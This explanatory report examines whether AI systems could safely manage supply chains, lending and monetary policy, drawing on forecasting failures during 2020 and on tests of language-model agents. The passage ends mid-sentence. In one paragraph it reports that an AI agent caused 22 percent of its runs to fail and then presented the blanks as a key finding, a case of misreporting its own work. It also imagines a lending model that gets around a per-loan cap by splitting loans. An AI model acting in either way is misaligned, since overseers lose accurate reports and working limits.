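# Whether AI systems could safely manage supply chains, credit and macroeconomic policy

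## Economic levers and what it means to hand one to an AI system

An economic lever is an instrument whose setting affects many people or firms at once. When a central bank raises its interest rate, borrowing becomes more expensive across the country. When a supermarket chain changes its formula for ordering stock, hundreds of suppliers may have to redo their production plans. Committees, officials and managers control these levers today, and most already rely on statistical models. Proposals to give AI systems more of this work range from better forecasts for an interest-rate committee to an algorithmic central bank with no committee. Whether that would be safe depends a good deal on the lever, because some take effect within days and others over years, and some mistakes are much easier to undo than others.

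### The levers and who sets them

The policy interest rate is the most closely watched economic lever. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans and which affects the rates on mortgages, credit cards and business loans. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, votes on a target range for it. The committee voted 12–0 to raise the range in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026), and then 10–2 on 28 October to leave it at 3¾ to 4 percent, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). The two dissenters had the same data as the other ten members. Such disagreement is ordinary, and it means there is no agreed set of right answers from which a machine could learn to set the rate.

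Legislatures set tax rates and the eligibility rules for transfers (payments from government to households, such as unemployment benefit), and agencies apply them case by case. Part of this lever already moves without a new decision. When people lose their jobs, more of them qualify for benefits and tax receipts fall, so the budget cushions a downturn under rules that legislators wrote years earlier. Economists call such rules automatic stabilisers.

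Lending standards are the conditions a borrower has to meet, such as a minimum credit score or a maximum loan for a given income. Each lender sets its own, while regulators require banks to hold enough capital to absorb losses. Nobody sets lending standards for the country as a whole, but lenders tend to tighten them together when they fear a recession. For a small firm looking for a loan, the effect is much like a rise in interest rates.

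Emergency liquidity is a lever that central banks hope not to use. Liquidity means cash, or assets that can quickly be turned into cash, available to make payments when they fall due. A bank with good loans can still fail if its depositors all want their money at once, so central banks lend to it against collateral. Officials have to judge within hours whether the bank is sound and what its collateral is worth. In the United States, emergency programmes that reach beyond ordinary banks also need the Treasury Secretary's approval.

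Purchasing managers and planners at private firms decide what to buy, when to buy it, and which route to ship it by. Unlike a single order, an ordering rule is an economic lever if it runs in every branch of a large chain or in software that many firms buy from the same vendor.

### The control loop

All five levers work through the same loop. Whoever holds the lever measures the economy, forecasts where it is heading, chooses an action, waits for the delayed effect, and measures again. A thermostat runs a similar loop, and engineers have a well-developed theory of how to keep such loops stable. The economic loop is harder to keep stable, partly because of the delay.

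Suppose inflation jumps to 2 percentage points above target, and each quarter a policymaker takes an action large enough to remove the whole gap. Write g(t) for the gap in quarter t. If the action works by the next quarter, then g(t+1) = g(t) − g(t) = 0 and the problem is over. Now let the same action take three quarters to work:

g(t+1) = g(t) − g(t−2)

The gap then runs 2, 2, 2, 0, −2, −4, −4, −2, 2, 6, 8, and the swings keep growing. The policymaker saw no improvement for three quarters, repeated the dose each time, and all three doses arrived. One remedy is to be timid. If each action removes only a quarter of the gap, inflation undershoots the target by less than 0.3 points and then settles. The other remedy is to forecast, which here means counting the doses already on their way and acting only on whatever gap they will leave. With a correct forecast one full dose is enough. With a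 wrong estimate of the delay, some of the swinging returns. (The same arithmetic contributes to the bullwhip effect, the growth of swings in orders as demand information passes up a supply chain.)

Real delays are uncertain as well as long. Six weeks after the September rise, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh could report only that credit had tightened for some businesses and households. He was "unwilling and unable" to call financial conditions tight overall, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

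Statisticians also revise economic measurements after publishing them. Warsh told reporters that they had revised growth in the first half of 2026 from 1.8 percent to 2.4 percent. Before official figures appear, central banks use nowcasts, which are model estimates of the economy's present state and can also be wrong. An AI system trained only on the final, corrected figures practises with information that no policymaker had at the time.

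Investors respond to interest rate decisions before they are made, which makes the effects of those decisions harder to measure. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), yields on US government bonds with two to ten years to run had climbed by about 0.35 percentage points before the September meeting, and investors already put high odds on a rate rise. The manager of the Fed's market operations attributed the shift in expectations partly to inflation data and partly to the committee's own communications, so some of the rate rise's effect came before the rise itself. Market commentators also blamed geopolitics, a Treasury programme to buy back debt, and heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure. An AI system trying to learn from this episode how a rate rise affects bond yields would have to separate these influences using a single event.

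The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships that hold under one policy can break when the policy changes, because people adapt to the new one. Automating an economic lever is such a change. Once traders or loan applicants work out how the system behaves, they will plan around it, and the data its designers relied on will not reflect this because they were collected before the system was in use.

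### Four kinds of algorithm

"AI system" is a loose term, and the algorithms that people propose for these jobs fail in different ways.

The simplest way to automate an economic lever is with a fixed formula, such as a policy rule, which turns economic data into a setting for the lever. The best-known policy rule, published by John Taylor in 1993, raises the interest rate by one and a half percentage points for each extra point of inflation and by half a point for each percent that output exceeds its sustainable level. A shop's reorder rule (when stock falls below 40 boxes, buy 100) is the same type of formula. Anyone can read a formula and work out beforehand what it will do, but it can't respond to anything its author left out.

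A trained predictor estimates a number from past examples, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. The estimate leads to a decision only when someone sets a rule for using it, such as refusing every applicant below a cut-off. The predictor's weakness is distribution shift, when the world changes and new data no longer resemble the data the model learned from. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's internal tests but far worse in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that simple regressions still dominate in some high-stakes fields, largely for safety reasons.

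Reinforcement learning goes further by training a system through trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. The reward comes from an objective function, the formula that scores outcomes. Training commonly takes many thousands of trials, but the FOMC's usual eight meetings a year would provide only 240 decisions in thirty years. Warsh has also announced that one of the 2027 meetings and probably two in 2028 will deal with strategy and include no vote on the rate. No country would agree to let a system practice on its economy anyway. Researchers therefore train such systems in simulated economies, often a DSGE model (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model), which central banks use to represent forward-looking households and firms. The system learns policy that is good for the simulation but may not be good for the real economy.

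Language-model agents are the newest kind. Each uses a large language model to take a series of actions, observing the results as it goes. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) distinguishes them from earlier tools because they can work across the whole workflow, interpreting mixed sources of data, reasoning about objectives, proposing actions and operating other software. It mainly argues that the danger to the financial system depends less on how capable each model is than on how institutions connect and govern the models. Some research combines language models with other kinds of system. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) ties them to simulated economies, and *Think, Speak, Decide* (2025) adds language to reinforcement learning for economic decisions.

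*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language-model agents to play the members of the FOMC. The agents read economic indicators and the Beige Book, the Fed's collection of reports on regional business conditions, then debated the options and voted. The best version predicted the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75 percent accuracy, equivalent to 15 of 16 meetings. That is well above the nine it would have got right by always guessing "no change". But the agents were scored on whether they matched the real committee, mistakes included. A perfect score would show that they could imitate the FOMC, but not whether they could set rates well when there was no committee decision to match.

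Evidence on AI agents in late 2026 points to a similar gap. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended tasks. Expert reviewers flatly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote for them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capability. In an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models satisfied 65 percent of the grading criteria and did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. That round left out a chart-making task used previously, because a model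 could now usually do it at the first attempt. One failure is particularly relevant to economic policy. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models under test. An AI system setting interest rates would make the same error if it mistook side effects of its own actions for news about the economy. Stock orders are easier to verify than interest-rate decisions, since a planner knows within days whether the shelf is empty, while economists still argue about rate decisions from decades ago.

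### How much the system decides

The delegation level is how much a system decides for itself. At the lowest level, it advises. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) describes how the European Central Bank uses machine learning to forecast inflation and assess inflation risks in real time, while people make the decision. One level up, the system acts after a person approves, as when inventory software drafts purchase orders and a planner checks and releases them. At the highest level, it acts alone within set limits. For example, some consumer lenders let a model approve or refuse small personal loans in minutes, without an employee reading the application, and cap how much the model may lend.

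Central banks do not seem to be in a hurry to give AI control over monetary policy. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves them, found that they expect AI to make the most difference in cybersecurity and much less in monetary policy, as CEO Magazyn Polska's *Banki centralne stawiają na AI. Cyberbezpieczeństwo przed polityką pieniężną* (2026) reported in October.

These levels describe formal authority, which can be a poor guide to influence. Mustacchi argues that a system that influences which trends and risks a central bank takes seriously also influences its decisions, even if humans cast every vote. Oversight is meaningful only when the people involved can understand the output, question it and reject it. A planner who has to release two thousand draft orders in a morning is approving them in name only. A system that acts alone within very narrow limits may have less effect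 than an advisory system whose forecasts nobody has time to check. The level is still worth stating because it determines who has to act to stop a mistake. Bad advice has no effect if people ignore it, but a system acting alone continues until somebody intervenes.

### What "safely" means

To manage a lever safely, a system has to pass five tests, and it can pass any four while failing the other. On average, its results should be at least as good as those of the people who would otherwise decide. Its worst cases should be tolerable. Its guardrails, which are fixed limits on what it may do regardless of what it calculates, should hold in practice. People should be able to reverse its actions, and someone should be accountable for the outcome.

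A decision-maker, human or machine, can behave well in every other respect and still get poor average results. The FOMC publishes its votes, explains its decisions and can change course at the next meeting, yet by Warsh's own account US inflation has run above the committee's 2 percent objective for close to six years. An automated rate-setter with the same safeguards could miss for just as long, and a fair assessment would compare it with the committee's actual record.

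Averages can hide the worst case. Suppose a model that approves loans beats human loan officers in each of eight good years by lending to a large group of borrowers the officers used to turn away. Most of these borrowers work in one industry, and when it shrinks they default together. The losses exceed everything the model had earned, even though every loan was within limits and a named manager was in charge throughout.

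A broken limit may do no visible harm. If a lender caps each loan but not the total lent to one customer, a system can get around the cap by splitting a large loan into ten small ones. If the borrower repays them all, the accounts look excellent and nobody learns that the total had no limit.

How easily a decision can be reversed depends more on the lever than on the software. A firm can often cancel an order, and a central bank can reverse a rate rise within weeks, although this will not bring back a company that closed in the meantime. Emergency loans are much harder to reverse. Once a failing bank has paid the cash out to its depositors, the central bank has only the collateral. Even an AI system with a good record and a firm cap on each loan could make a payment that nobody can recall.

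A system can fail the last test even when all its numbers are good. Mustacchi writes that an algorithm cannot defend a decision in public or take responsibility for an error, and that as its outputs pass through technical teams and policymakers, it may become harder to tell who is actually responsible, even if formal responsibility stays clear. Legal responsibility is a separate matter, since a court may well hold a firm liable even when its own staff cannot reconstruct why the model refused a loan.

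Strengthening a system on one test can weaken it on another. A guardrail that let an automated rate-setter move by no more than a quarter of a point per meeting would prevent wild swings. It would also have blocked the Fed's full-point cut at an unscheduled meeting on Sunday 15 March 2020, when markets were seizing up as the pandemic spread.

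## Forecasting when an economy breaks with its past

When the Federal Reserve made that cut, the latest official unemployment rate was 3.5 percent, among the lowest in half a century, and no official figure yet showed a recession. An automated rate-setter relying on such figures would have had no basis for a cut. By May the figures were so extreme that some standard models produced nonsensical results from them. When an economy breaks with its past, models often miss the shock as it arrives and then overreact once it appears in the data.

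### Why a model fails in a shock

A very small model is enough to produce both failures. Suppose a forecaster predicts next month's change in the unemployment rate from this month's:

next change = b × this change

The rate moved by 0.1 points in each of 100 calm months. The next move went the same way 75 times and the opposite way 25 times. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line to data, sets b to the sum of (this change × next change) divided by the sum of (this change)². Here that is 0.5 / 1, so b = 0.5. Over these months, the formula is never off by more than 0.15 points.

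In March 2020 US unemployment rose from 3.5 to 4.4 percent. From that rise of 0.9 points, the formula forecasts a rate of about 4.9 percent for April, but the actual rate was 14.7 percent. If the forecaster now refits the formula with the new month included, March's rise of 0.9 and April's rise of 10.3 add 9.27 to the top of the fraction and 0.81 to the bottom. This one month outweighs a hundred earlier ones, and b jumps from 0.5 to 5.4. The refitted formula predicts that unemployment will rise by another 56 points in May, to 70 percent, but it actually fell that month.

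The April miss is a clear example of distribution shift. The calm months contained only changes of a tenth of a point, so they held no information about what follows a rise nine times as large. Governments also did not close workplaces to slow a virus in any of those months.

More data would help only if it covered more crises. A UK dataset that starts in 1998 contains one recession before 2020, and adding another hundred economic series doesn't change that, because they all cover the same recession.

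The data also arrive late. On 30 April 2020, weeks into the shutdowns, the latest official US figures on unemployment, consumption and industrial production were for March. Later revisions add to the problem, because a model can treat a correction as a change in the economy.

The Lucas critique is a different kind of problem, because it would remain even with plentiful and timely data. Suppose wage growth follows this equation:

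wage growth = 2 + k × (last year's inflation − 2)

While people trust the central bank to keep inflation at 2 percent, they ignore a temporary jump in energy prices, and k, the share of above-target inflation that workers recover in wages, is close to zero. A model fitted in those years predicts that inflation of 8 percent will leave wage growth at 2 percent and fade by itself. A central bank that believed the model would leave interest rates alone. But once workers noticed that the bank no longer reacted to inflation, they would ask for higher wages to make up for it. If k rose to 0.8, wage growth would be 6.8 percent and the inflation would persist, so the bank would have made the forecast wrong by acting on it.

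Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, describe how this argument pushed economists towards DSGE models, which build in people's expectations instead of relying on past correlations. That helps only if the modeller has the expectations right. (Their own simulated economy also had trouble with abrupt turning points such as 2020.)

### What the models did in 2020

A vector autoregression, or VAR, is a larger version of the formula above that predicts each of several series from the recent values of all of them. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, ran one with eleven US series going back to 1964. They deliberately kept its design unchanged, and they published its forecasts every month from April 2020, so nobody could tune the results afterwards.

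The April forecast for the second quarter was a 2.8 percent fall in GDP and unemployment of 5.2 percent. GDP actually fell by 9.4 percent and unemployment averaged 13.1 percent. In May, with the April figures included, the VAR's forecast was far too pessimistic. Past shocks had faded slowly, so the model projected that GDP would stay 15 to 20 percent below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13 percent throughout. By then GDP had recovered and unemployment was below 6 percent.

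The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll by the Philadelphia Fed, did much better that spring. Its members had a week or two longer to gather information and could use their judgment to adjust their models' output. But from July, the unmodified VAR matched the survey's accuracy and did better on GDP and industrial production. This suggests that the pandemic was an enormous shock to the economy but did not much change how output and jobs recover.

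Faster data would have helped with part of the April problem. The Weekly Economic Index combines ten weekly series on US activity, eight of which are available by the Thursday after the week ends. *US Economic Activity During the Early Weeks of the SARS-Cov-2 Outbreak* (Lewis, Mertens and Stock, 2020) reported that the index began to fall steeply in the week ending 21 March. A week later it stood at −6.19 percent, on a scale matched to annual GDP growth. That reading came a month before the VAR's mild forecast. *Measuring real activity using a weekly economic index* (Lewis, Mertens and colleagues) found that the index tracked GDP well in the first half of 2020 but less well in the second.

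The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast estimates GDP growth for the current quarter every week. It assumes that a few hidden common factors drive 35 economic series. When a new figure differs from the model's prediction, the model changes its GDP estimate by the difference multiplied by a weight. The bank suspended publication in September 2021 because pandemic data had made the model hard to estimate, and resumed on 8 September 2023. According to Liberty Street Economics, the bank's blog, the new version allows the typical size of shocks to vary over time and treats extreme readings as outliers. It also has an extra factor that operates only from March to September 2020.

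Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, reconstructed the estimates the new version would have produced each week with the data available at the time. For the second quarter of 2020, its estimate of annualised growth was −2.2 percent on 3 April and −16.4 percent two weeks later. When the April job figures came out in early May, the estimate fell to −143.1 percent, an impossible figure because no economy can shrink by more than 100 percent. The final estimate was −36.6 percent, not far from the first official figure of −32.9 percent.

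Any economist would have rejected the −143.1 figure. An automated system would need a rule to do so, and a rule based on past experience might well have rejected the true figure too. The model's own measure of uncertainty would have been little help, because its 68 percent probability band around the final estimate was only 2.8 points wide at the end of the quarter, too narrow to include the official estimate.

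This was also a favorable test, since the designers knew about the pandemic when they built the model. The nowcast's mean squared error, the average of its squared misses, was 1.3 before the pandemic and 7.7 from late 2020 to early 2023, even without the two most extreme quarters. The typical miss therefore grew from about 1.1 percentage points to 2.8. On the day before the official release for the first quarter of 2022, the model estimated growth of 4.1 percent, but the release showed a fall of 1.4 percent. It got the direction wrong again in the following quarter. In this period, its estimates a month before the release were slightly better than its final ones, so the extra data had made it worse.

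### Repairing the models

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, found the same explosion in a full-sized model as in the formula with b = 5.4. When they treated March, April and May 2020 as ordinary months, the results were so unreasonable that they did not print them. They fixed this by multiplying the expected size of shocks in each of those months by a factor estimated from the data, which was about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May, compared with 1 in a normal month. Fitting the model then means dividing each month's data by its factor, so a month with a factor of 70 gets 1/4,900 of the usual weight. In the small example, this weighting brings b back from 5.4 to 0.502.

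Schorfheide and Song recommend the simpler approach of leaving out March to June 2020 and keeping everything after. The choice hardly affects the estimates of the model's coefficients, and Lenza and Primiceri agree that dropping the months is acceptable for that purpose, but they object to it for forecasting. A model estimated without the pandemic months will have probability bands that are too narrow, because it treats the coming months as if they will be as calm as 2019. Schorfheide and Song also tested the rescaling method and found the opposite fault. Its central forecasts were similar to theirs, but its bands were far too wide because the method lets the extra volatility fade slowly. Lenza and Primiceri first wrote that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but they softened this claim to "may underestimate" in the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression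 after March 2020* (2022).

The width of the bands would matter a good deal to a system that sets interest rates, since it should act more cautiously when its forecasts are less certain. Both repairs also depend on a person having noticed that March 2020 was abnormal. Lenza and Primiceri say their method is simple because they knew exactly when the volatility began. Models that estimate changes in volatility from past data would have had difficulty, since past volatility had never changed by anything like a factor of 70. In the next crisis, an automated forecaster would have to determine for itself, within weeks, whether the data reflected a few abnormal months or a lasting change in the economy. It should discount the new data in the first case and the old data in the second.

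### Whether machine learning caught the recession

Machine learning can fit more complicated patterns than a VAR, but some popular methods can't predict a fall deeper than any in their training data, which is a handicap in a crisis. A random forest sorts past months into groups by their characteristics and forecasts the average outcome of the groups that the present month falls into. That average can't lie outside the range of past outcomes, so if hours worked never fell by more than 2 percent in the training data, the forest can't predict a fall of 10 percent, whatever the other indicators show.

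*Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) compared forests, neural networks and linear models on 112 monthly UK indicators, forecasting one to three months ahead. It also tested a hybrid, the macroeconomic random forest. An ordinary forest predicts the average of each group of past observations, but the hybrid fits a small linear equation in each group, so it can predict values unlike any in its past data. The benchmark was an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values.

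Hours worked swung more sharply than ever before, and only the hybrids beat the benchmark in forecasting them one month ahead. The hybrids' mean squared errors were 22 to 31 percent lower than the benchmark's, while those of the other nonlinear methods were 5 to 50 percent higher and those of the linear models higher still. The hybrids did better because they reacted faster and more strongly once the first bad figures were in, not because they foresaw the recession.

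Forecasts of housing costs in the retail price index show the limits of learning from one past crisis. The only recession in the training data was that of 2008, when activity and house prices collapsed together. Most of the data-rich models therefore predicted a housing collapse in 2020, though an economist could have recognised that 2020, unlike 2008, was not a housing crisis. The linear data-rich models had squared errors more than ten times the benchmark's.

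Employment forecasts went wrong for a reason closer to the Lucas critique. A linear model that had done slightly better than the hybrid before the pandemic predicted a catastrophic loss of jobs. But the government was by then paying firms to keep their staff, which broke the old relation between output and employment, so employment barely moved while output collapsed.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues warn that the pandemic sample covers less than a year. They looked closely at four series, and in each one the best model from 2008 to 2019 was no longer the best in 2020, so a central bank that chose by past accuracy would have picked the wrong model. For hours worked, the best model before 2020 was a neural network, which hardly responded to the shock.

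### The inflation that nearly everyone missed

In spring 2020, forecasters who used judgment did better than an unadjusted model, but both then missed the rise in inflation. In late 2020, Schorfheide and Song's VAR and the surveyed professionals both expected US inflation to stay around 2 percent throughout 2021. It reached about 7 percent by the end of that year, and British inflation passed 11 percent in 2022.

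The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), compared the Bank with six other central banks. The Bank's forecasts had become significantly less accurate, but those of the other central banks and of other UK forecasters had worsened by a comparable amount. The errors were large and moved together across countries. Bernanke attributed them mainly to global shocks that markets and outside experts had also failed to predict, such as the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine and the long disruption of supply chains. He thought unusually large errors were "probably inevitable".

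The review found that some of the Bank's key software was out of date and that its main model, a DSGE model called COMPASS, had significant shortcomings. Staff built each forecast by making small changes to the last one and used their own judgment to compensate for problems in the models. Bernanke warned that both habits could make the Bank slower to recognise that the economy had changed. Human judgment had rescued forecasts in 2020, but it could also hide a broken model. He also recommended that a new framework should not assume that long-term inflation expectations always stay anchored, meaning that people keep believing in the inflation target. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* identifies too much faith in that assumption as a probable reason the Bank first thought the surge in inflation was temporary. In terms of the wage equation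 above, the Bank had assumed that k would stay near zero.

Bank of England officials have since acknowledged that their forecasts of wage growth and inflation "proved repeatedly too low" from 2022, according to Yahoo Finance's *Bank of England admits inflation bungle* (2026). Bad luck alone should produce misses in both directions. A series of shocks that all pushed prices up could explain some of the errors, but they look at least partly like the result of a fault in the method. Bernanke's emphasis on global shocks tends to play down that possibility.

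This episode weakens both the case for automated forecasting and the case against it. Human forecasters did poorly in 2021, but a system trained on the same quiet decades, or on their forecasts, would probably have missed the surge too.

### Look-ahead bias

Language models seem able to avoid some of these problems. They can process the news without waiting for official statistics, and their training data includes accounts of many crises that no dataset covers. But they are hard to test on past events. The training data of a model trained in 2025 includes accounts of the lockdowns, the furlough schemes and the inflation that followed. If a researcher asks the model to forecast the second quarter of 2020 from information available that April, a good answer may come from memory. This error is called look-ahead bias, and it occurs when a model in a backtest already has information from after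 the date being predicted.

Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably stop it from using later information. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that language models in a Federal Reserve study could roughly date the release of past economic figures but were sometimes off by several days. A model that makes such errors can't reliably limit itself to the information available on a given day.

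Researchers have devised several checks. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses four of them on currency forecasts:

- It tests whether the model remembers when data releases took place.
- It compares an older and a newer GPT model over the period after the older one's training data end. If the newer one does better only there, memory is a likely reason.
- It tests whether the model has memorised how economic data correlated with later currency returns.
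- It builds a portfolio purely from the returns the model recalls, and uses that as a benchmark for the forecasts to beat.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures recall directly. The researchers give the model only a firm's name, its stock ticker and a date, with no news, and use the answer to estimate how likely the model is to have memorized the outcome. They then check whether its forecasts from text are more accurate where recall is stronger. Economic reasoning should work about as well on firms whose outcomes the model hasn't memorized, so if accuracy rises with recall, the backtest is contaminated. However, failing to find contamination does not prove that a backtest is free of it.

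These doubts apply to a lot of promising work. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) used a language model to combine the forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey of professionals, and the combined forecast beat a simple average, especially one year ahead. This result is useful if the model's training data did not already reveal which experts had turned out to be right. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared the same survey with more than 2,000 "synthetic forecasters", each a language model playing a different persona. All of these personas rely on the memory of the same underlying model, however many there are.

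### Forecasting figures that do not exist yet

The surest way to rule out look-ahead bias is to have a model forecast a number before it is published. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four language-model agents with web search forecast sixteen US indicators every hour until each official release, from December 2025 to May 2026. When the agents kept forecasting for five days after a release, their forecasts jumped to the published value, which shows how badly a test on old data can mislead.

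To get one score for sixteen different indicators, they used the stock market as a yardstick. They first estimated from past data how far share-price futures move when a figure differs from the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. An agent that departs from the consensus is implicitly predicting such a move, while the consensus itself implies none. With E for the sum of squared errors in these predicted moves:

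score = (E of consensus − E of agent) / (E of consensus + E of agent)

A score of zero means a tie with the consensus. GPT-5 scored +0.004, so its squared error was about 0.8 percent smaller, a negligible difference. The other three agents did somewhat worse than the professionals, and the smallest of them did no better than a simple statistical model. A second round in July and August 2026 compared three versions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

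| Agent | Period of the test | Score | Squared error compared with the professional consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | December 2025 to May 2026 | +0.004 | 0.8% smaller |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search | July to August 2026 | −0.080 | 17% larger |
| The same, with a financial-analysis tool | July to August 2026 | −0.055 | 12% larger |
| The same, as a team of agents | July to August 2026 | +0.020 | 4% smaller |

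Matching the consensus is an achievement because it is notoriously hard to beat. The agents did best on production and housing. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Fed targets accounted for 87 percent of the average agent's shortfall, so the agents were weakest on inflation, which matters most for setting interest rates. Zhao and colleagues also had the agents place simulated hourly bets. On GDP, three of the four agents earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast would have, and only the New York Fed's nowcast beat all four. However, GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on a single GDP figure, and one release settled them all, so they provide much less evidence than 1,423 independent bets would.

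The agents could react to news faster than a model that waits for monthly data, such as the VAR of April 2020. On 8 April 2026, GPT-5's estimate of March inflation jumped from about 2.7 to 3 percent within hours, after a report on petrol stocks and the release of the Fed's minutes. It then stayed close to the figure published two days later.

The team of agents, in which one gathered evidence and another checked it, scored better than the single agent partly because its forecasts stayed closer to the consensus. In units of each indicator's usual surprise, the team's forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.26 on average and the single agent's by 0.97, while the actual figures differed by 0.62. The team also got the direction of the surprise right 54 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the single agent. Staying close to professional forecasters helps in ordinary months, but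 in early 2021 it would have meant sharing their mistake about inflation.

Nothing on the scale of spring 2020 happened during either round. The nearest recent evidence on how models perform during a break comes from statistical models. *LGB+* (2026) compared econometric models, machine learning and a pretrained neural network with the Survey of Professional Forecasters on US data, and concluded that the forecasters' judgment and fresher information still give them an advantage when policy shifts change the regime. Language-model agents have access to much of the same information, but it is unknown whether they can exercise similar judgment, because a fair test needs a crisis that is not in their training data.

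## Setting interest rates and taxes by algorithm

A central bank that forecasts 3 percent inflation still has to decide what interest rate to set. A person or a formula can make that decision, and economists were proposing formulas long before anyone could train a machine to do it. Newer systems either learn their own rules in simulated economies or imitate the committees that set rates today, and researchers still judge them against the old formulas.

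### From Friedman's rule to an algorithmic Fed

In 1960 the economist Milton Friedman proposed that the Federal Reserve stop trying to steer the economy and instead increase the money stock at a fixed rate of between 3 and 5 percent a year. His main reason was that monetary policy takes effect after long and unpredictable delays, so officials can easily do harm by reacting to current figures. He also thought the Fed's record was poor, above all in the early 1930s, when it let the US money stock shrink by about a third.

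The proposal builds on an accounting identity:

money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times the average dollar changes hands in a year. Money growth plus velocity growth roughly equals inflation plus output growth. If velocity is steady and the economy can grow by 3 percent a year, money growth of 5 percent gives 2 percent inflation. But if people start holding on to their money and velocity falls by 4 percent, total spending grows by only 1 percent, so either prices fall or output grows more slowly than 3 percent. The rule does not adjust money growth in response. Velocity became erratic in the early 1980s, partly because new kinds of bank account changed how people used money, and central banks that had adopted money targets gradually dropped them. Friedman conceded in 2003 that targeting the quantity of money had not been a success.

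Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and biographer of the former Fed chair Alan Greenspan, revived the idea of an automatic Fed in *The New York Times* on 26 November 2026. In "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots", he wrote that advances in AI mean "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come", and proposed calling the system Milton. The blogger Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*, welcomed the essay, including its praise of Milton Friedman and the quantity theory of money, which holds that the money stock drives the price level.

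The name Milton only partly fits the proposal, because Friedman wanted to remove judgment from monetary policy. His rule needed no forecast, and the public could easily check whether the Fed had followed it. An AI system that weighs hundreds of data series and makes a new decision at each meeting would still use judgment. The case for such a system must be that it would judge better than a committee, perhaps because it can process more information and does not need to be reappointed. That may be true, but it is not Friedman's argument, and his point about delays also applies to an AI system.

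### The Taylor rule and its inputs

The Taylor rule avoids the trouble with velocity because it sets the interest rate directly. Written out in full, it is:

i = r* + π + 0.5 × (π − π*) + 0.5 × y

Here i is the policy interest rate, π is inflation and π* is the inflation target. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. The neutral real rate, r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that would neither speed up nor slow down the economy.

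Suppose inflation is 3 percent, the target is 2 percent, the neutral real rate is 1 percent and there is no output gap. The rule gives:

i = 1 + 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 percent

Nobody can observe the neutral real rate, however, and economists' estimates of it differ. If it is 0.5 percent, the answer falls to 4 percent, and if it is 1.5 percent, the answer rises to 5 percent. That range equals four ordinary quarter-point Fed moves. The output gap is also an estimate, and an error of one percentage point moves the answer by half a point. The formula is transparent, but much of the decision is made in choosing the inputs.

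In a small illustration of this on his blog, Fitzgerald asks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around Fed meetings to act as the central bank under a written mandate. Platformonomics' *Federal Reserve Issues Federal Agentic Market Committee Statement (October 2026)* (2026) prints the full mandate, which sets a 2 percent inflation target and maximum sustainable employment as the only goals, makes a Taylor-type rule the default, caps rate changes at half a point outside emergencies and requires an explanation for any departure from the rule. In October 2026, ChatGPT and Claude voted to hold the rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, and Gemini voted to raise it.

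The chatbots disagreed about the inputs. Claude put the neutral rate at 1 percent and inflation at about 3, which gives 4.5 percent under the formula above. ChatGPT's figures of 0.75 and 3.4 give 4.85 percent, and Gemini's give between 5 and 5.35. But the inputs do not fully explain the votes, since all of these rates were well above the existing range and two of the three chatbots still chose to hold. Those two relied on a clause in the mandate that favors caution when the data are uncertain. A mandate that combines a default rule with such a clause leaves a good deal of discretion to whoever applies it.

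### Training a rate-setter by trial and error

Taylor chose the two weights of 0.5 in his rule himself, but a system trained with reinforcement learning can learn how to respond to each set of conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025) built several systems that set interest rates this way.

They began by building an economy for the system to practise on. Using quarterly US data from 1955 to 2025, they estimated linear equations that predict next quarter's inflation, unemployment and output gap from this quarter's values and the interest rate. Random shocks of a realistic size keep the simulated economy moving. Each quarter, the system can cut the rate by half a point, leave it alone or raise it by half a point, and it then receives a reward:

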